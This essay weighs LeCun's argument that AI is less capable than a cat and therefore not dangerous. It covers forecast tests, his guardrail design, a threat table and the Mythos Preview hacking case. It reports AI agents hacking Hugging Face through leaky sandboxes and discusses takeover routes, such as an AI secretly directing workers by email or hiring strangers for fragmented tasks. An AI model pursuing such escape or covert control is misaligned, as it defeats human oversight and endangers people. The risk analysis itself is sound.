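Someone who shares Brown's confidence might forecast that by December 31, 2027, a general-purpose assistant on public sale will watch a live kitchen camera and give a spoken warning within five seconds of the first dangerous flame. The cook will have asked only for a recipe. The assistant must give this warning in at least 45 of 50 new scenes and raise no more than two false alarms in another 50, which include candles and a flambé. The harness may supply pictures and sound, but no smoke alarm or separate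 fire detector.

A pass mark of 45 out of 50 should make a lucky pass unlikely. If the scenes are independent, an assistant whose true rate of timely warnings is 80% has about a 5% chance of reaching it, while one with a true rate of 95% has about a 96% chance. The test also includes scenes with no dangerous fire, because otherwise an assistant could pass by shouting "fire" every few seconds.

Using LeCun's dishwasher example, a critic could forecast that by December 31, 2028, no robot under an assistant's control will clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher in at least eight of ten unfamiliar homes, taking no more than 30 minutes and breaking nothing. The robot would be allowed a ready-made policy for walking and balance, but not a separate policy that people trained to handle dishes. The developer could train the assistant itself on dishes, and the assistant could write or train its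 own controller.

The forecast tests only the ways of supplying the ability that this limit allows. If a robot succeeds only with a ready-made dish policy, the critic wins, even though the household gets clean plates. A company interested in clean plates would want a second forecast that allows the policy.

If no robot passes by 2028, premise 3 could still be false, because one might pass in 2030. The result should change people's confidence all the same, and by how much depends on what each side expected. Suppose the critic's view gives a robot a 10% chance of passing and the defender's view gives it 70%. An observer who begins undecided, with 50% on each view, should move to

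0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%

for the defender's view if a robot passes, and to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

if none does. Both sides should write down their probabilities before the test. If they both say 40%, the outcome can't favour either view, and they need to find an ability that they really disagree about.

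## Whether the argument shows that assistants are not dangerous

Yann LeCun's claim about the danger of AI is narrower than the headlines suggest, and some of his reasons don't depend on the comparison with cats. People often use that comparison to argue that AI poses no serious danger, and they usually quote him. Anyone who expects robots to fail the dishwasher test might also draw that conclusion.

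### What LeCun said

The best-known version of the argument comes from Christopher Mims's Wall Street Journal article "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat" (October 11, 2024). When Mims asked whether AIs would soon be powerful enough to endanger us, LeCun answered, "That's complete B.S.," according to Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024). In a separate comparison, included in a longer extract on Slashdot, LeCun says cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason, and a capacity for planning, all of which he thinks leading AI models lack. He doesn't list fast reactions. He also said that human-level AI could easily take decades.

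Two years later, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), an interview in Fortune, reported that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Despite the headline, "zero concerns" in the interview refers to recent incidents with rogue AI agents. In one of them, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun said the agents did exactly what people had asked. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed test environments that should have contained them, for being "leaky and horribly designed".

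He gave more reasons in Seoul that October. inews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) reports his view that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. Outside mathematics and software, he said, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, and developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes a talk in which he compared language models to the printing press and said email brought spam and scams, problems that people then fixed.

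In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He expects people to remain "their boss" and to choose what they work on.

### A design with built-in guardrails

His confidence about those later machines rests partly on how he would build them. LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, describes a system that uses a world model to predict the result of each possible plan and then picks the plan with the lowest cost. One part of the cost measures how far the final result is from the goal. The rest comes from guardrails, permanent terms that penalise dangerous situations. If *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the predicted states after each step, *T* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost, the system minimises

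*T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ).

The guardrails apply to every step, so a plan that burns the cook halfway through scores poorly even if it puts out the fire. LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". The system checks each plan before acting, whereas an assistant trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail when someone words a request in a new way.

That would be a real advantage, but the guardrails can only judge what the world model predicts. Imagine a kitchen robot whose cost is the number of seconds it needs to put out the fire plus 100 times the predicted chance of burning the cook:

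| Plan | Time | Burn risk, good world model | Cost | Burn risk, poor world model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water on the oil | 5 s | 60% | 65 | 1% | 6 |
| Cover the pan | 12 s | 1% | 13 | 1% | 13 |

The guardrail is the same in both cases, but the robot covers the pan with the good model and pours the water with the poor one, which hasn't learned what water does to burning oil. Someone also has to think of every danger that needs a guardrail. Today's assistants don't use this design, so it can't make them safe.

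LeCun's criticisms of assistants make them sound less safe. In the same slides, he calls language models "not controllable", which is hard to reconcile with his assurance in Seoul. In the lecture that Brown University reported, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". So if assistants can't predict consequences as well as a cat can, we should expect more accidents, at least when they have the power to act.

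He used to rely on human caution to prevent them. In Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), he was confident that people are "not stupid enough" to give infinite power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Leaky sandboxes make it harder to trust that people will test carefully, even though a leak doesn't give a system infinite power.

### The missing premise

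Concluding that assistants are not dangerous because they are less capable than a cat requires assuming that serious harm depends on the abilities in which cats are ahead. In the usual version of the argument, these are perceiving the physical world and reacting to it quickly.

Something can be dangerous without perceiving or understanding the world. Smallpox, caused by a virus that perceives nothing, killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a US government estimate, though it could not perceive or understand what it was destroying.

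LeCun could fairly reply that neither of them could have taken control of humanity. People would try to reverse a takeover, so an AI would have to plan and adapt to keep control. That is a better argument, but it covers only one kind of catastrophe, so it doesn't show that assistants are harmless. It also relies on assistants being weak at planning and memory, and their planning has improved a lot since 2024.

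A person can doubt that language models will reach AGI and still think they are dangerous. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he also writes that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks.

### Which threats need a body or quick reactions

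How much protection slow reactions and poor perception give depends on the threat:

| Threat | What the AI has to do | Is a slow system that works mainly with text enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Read code, find flaws and write programs that exploit them | Yes |
| Help with biological weapons | Explain, plan and solve problems for a person in a laboratory | Yes for advice, no for the laboratory work |
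| Persuasion | Write messages and hold conversations | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Write code, run experiments and choose the next ones | Mostly, since the experiments run on computers |
| Physical force | Act among people who move and resist | No, unless people or faster machines do the physical part |

Attacking software is largely a turn-based task. Code stays the same while a model reads it, so the model can spend hours looking for a flaw and then write a program to exploit it that runs in a fraction of a second. Defenders may respond during an attack, but people usually need minutes or hours, so a model that reasons for thirty seconds can keep up.

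A person making a biological weapon would do the physical work, and could wait a minute for an assistant's advice when an experiment takes days. LeCun's point that models mostly reproduce existing knowledge is somewhat reassuring here, because a determined person can find textbook facts without AI. It is less reassuring when a model can work out why a particular experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Those people would still need materials and practical skill, so the assistant's inability to do the physical work leaves a barrier.

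An assistant doesn't need a body to persuade people, and voice assistants already reply at about the speed of human conversation. LeCun himself sees a political danger in assistants. French Tech Journal reports his warning that they will control what information reaches people, and that democracy is "in big trouble" unless people can choose among many different assistants.

Automated AI research doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it could make the other threats worse. Assistants already do a growing share of AI research at Anthropic, and this research might produce a better robot controller.

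The comparison with cats is most relevant to physical force. A robot that had to chase or restrain someone would need to see well and react quickly, and assistants are still poor at much easier physical tasks. But an ordinary autopilot can keep a drone in the air while a slow assistant chooses the destination. An assistant could also get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them, or work for people who already want to do harm. Lacking a body therefore restricts an AI that acts alone much more than one with human helpers.

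### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but judged its hacking ability too risky for general release. It limited access to selected organisations through the Project Glasswing programme, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes a general-purpose language model that, without human guidance, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

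Mythos Preview nearly always failed at simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm, but this did not limit its hacking.

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so the claim needs outside checking. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked separately at how well Mythos finds flaws and how well it develops exploits, which are working methods for taking advantage of a known flaw.

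Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to assess exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

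The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many new serious flaws as the 2025 baseline, and in May about 3.6 times as many. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the organisations also spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May, they found no more flaws per dollar than before.

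The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, so the practical gain is unclear. Its clearer advantages are fewer false alarms overall and more accurate ratings of how serious a flaw is.

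*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February. This raises the estimated growth from about 2.8 to 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though nobody yet knew whether this was a one-time jump. LeCun may be right that AI improves gradually, but progress at this speed leaves defenders little time.

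The worst fears did not come true that spring. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that security experts reacted more calmly than governments. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that such models still needed people to direct them and check their results. This is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster but weaker evidence of safety, because attackers can supply skilled people too, and Anthropic's restriction may have prevented some harm.

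Restricting one company's model may not work for long. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it as a sign that the agencies accept that malicious users will get these abilities.

The case shows that an assistant without an animal's physical skills can be dangerous enough for its developer to restrict it. It doesn't show that such a system could cause human extinction, which would take much more than breaking into computers.

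### What survives of the argument

An AI with little physical control is limited in what it can do alone against everyone's wishes. Power stations, chip factories and data centres need workers to maintain them, so an AI that got rid of those workers would soon lose its electricity. Until robots can replace these workers, any plan that requires the AI to keep running depends on their cooperation, which they could refuse.

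This protection doesn't apply to an AI whose goal doesn't require its own survival, or to a person who uses AI to make a weapon. Workers can also be necessary without being in charge. Many already take instructions by email from managers they have never met, and they might not notice if an AI were writing the emails.

The need for robots may also delay some scenarios. Even after someone designs robots that can do general maintenance, factories have to build enough of them. If the world started with 10,000 and their number doubled every year, reaching 10 million would take ten years. AI might shorten that by improving the factories, but it couldn't skip building the robots. This delay doesn't apply to hacking, persuasion or AI research, so it is no reason to postpone work on those risks.

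What is left of the argument would be weakened if a robot under an assistant's control kept a data centre running for a month with nobody on site, making unexpected repairs as needed. It would also be weakened if an assistant could carry out difficult biological work in an automated laboratory without skilled staff. Such a laboratory could come sooner than a general maintenance robot, because people can arrange a laboratory's equipment to suit the machines.

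The protection could also disappear without any progress in robotics, because agents might hire people to do physical work for them. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a budget and a harmless project, such as building a garden shed, and letting it hire strangers who each know only their own part of the job. If agents could reliably finish such projects, their lack of hands would matter much less.
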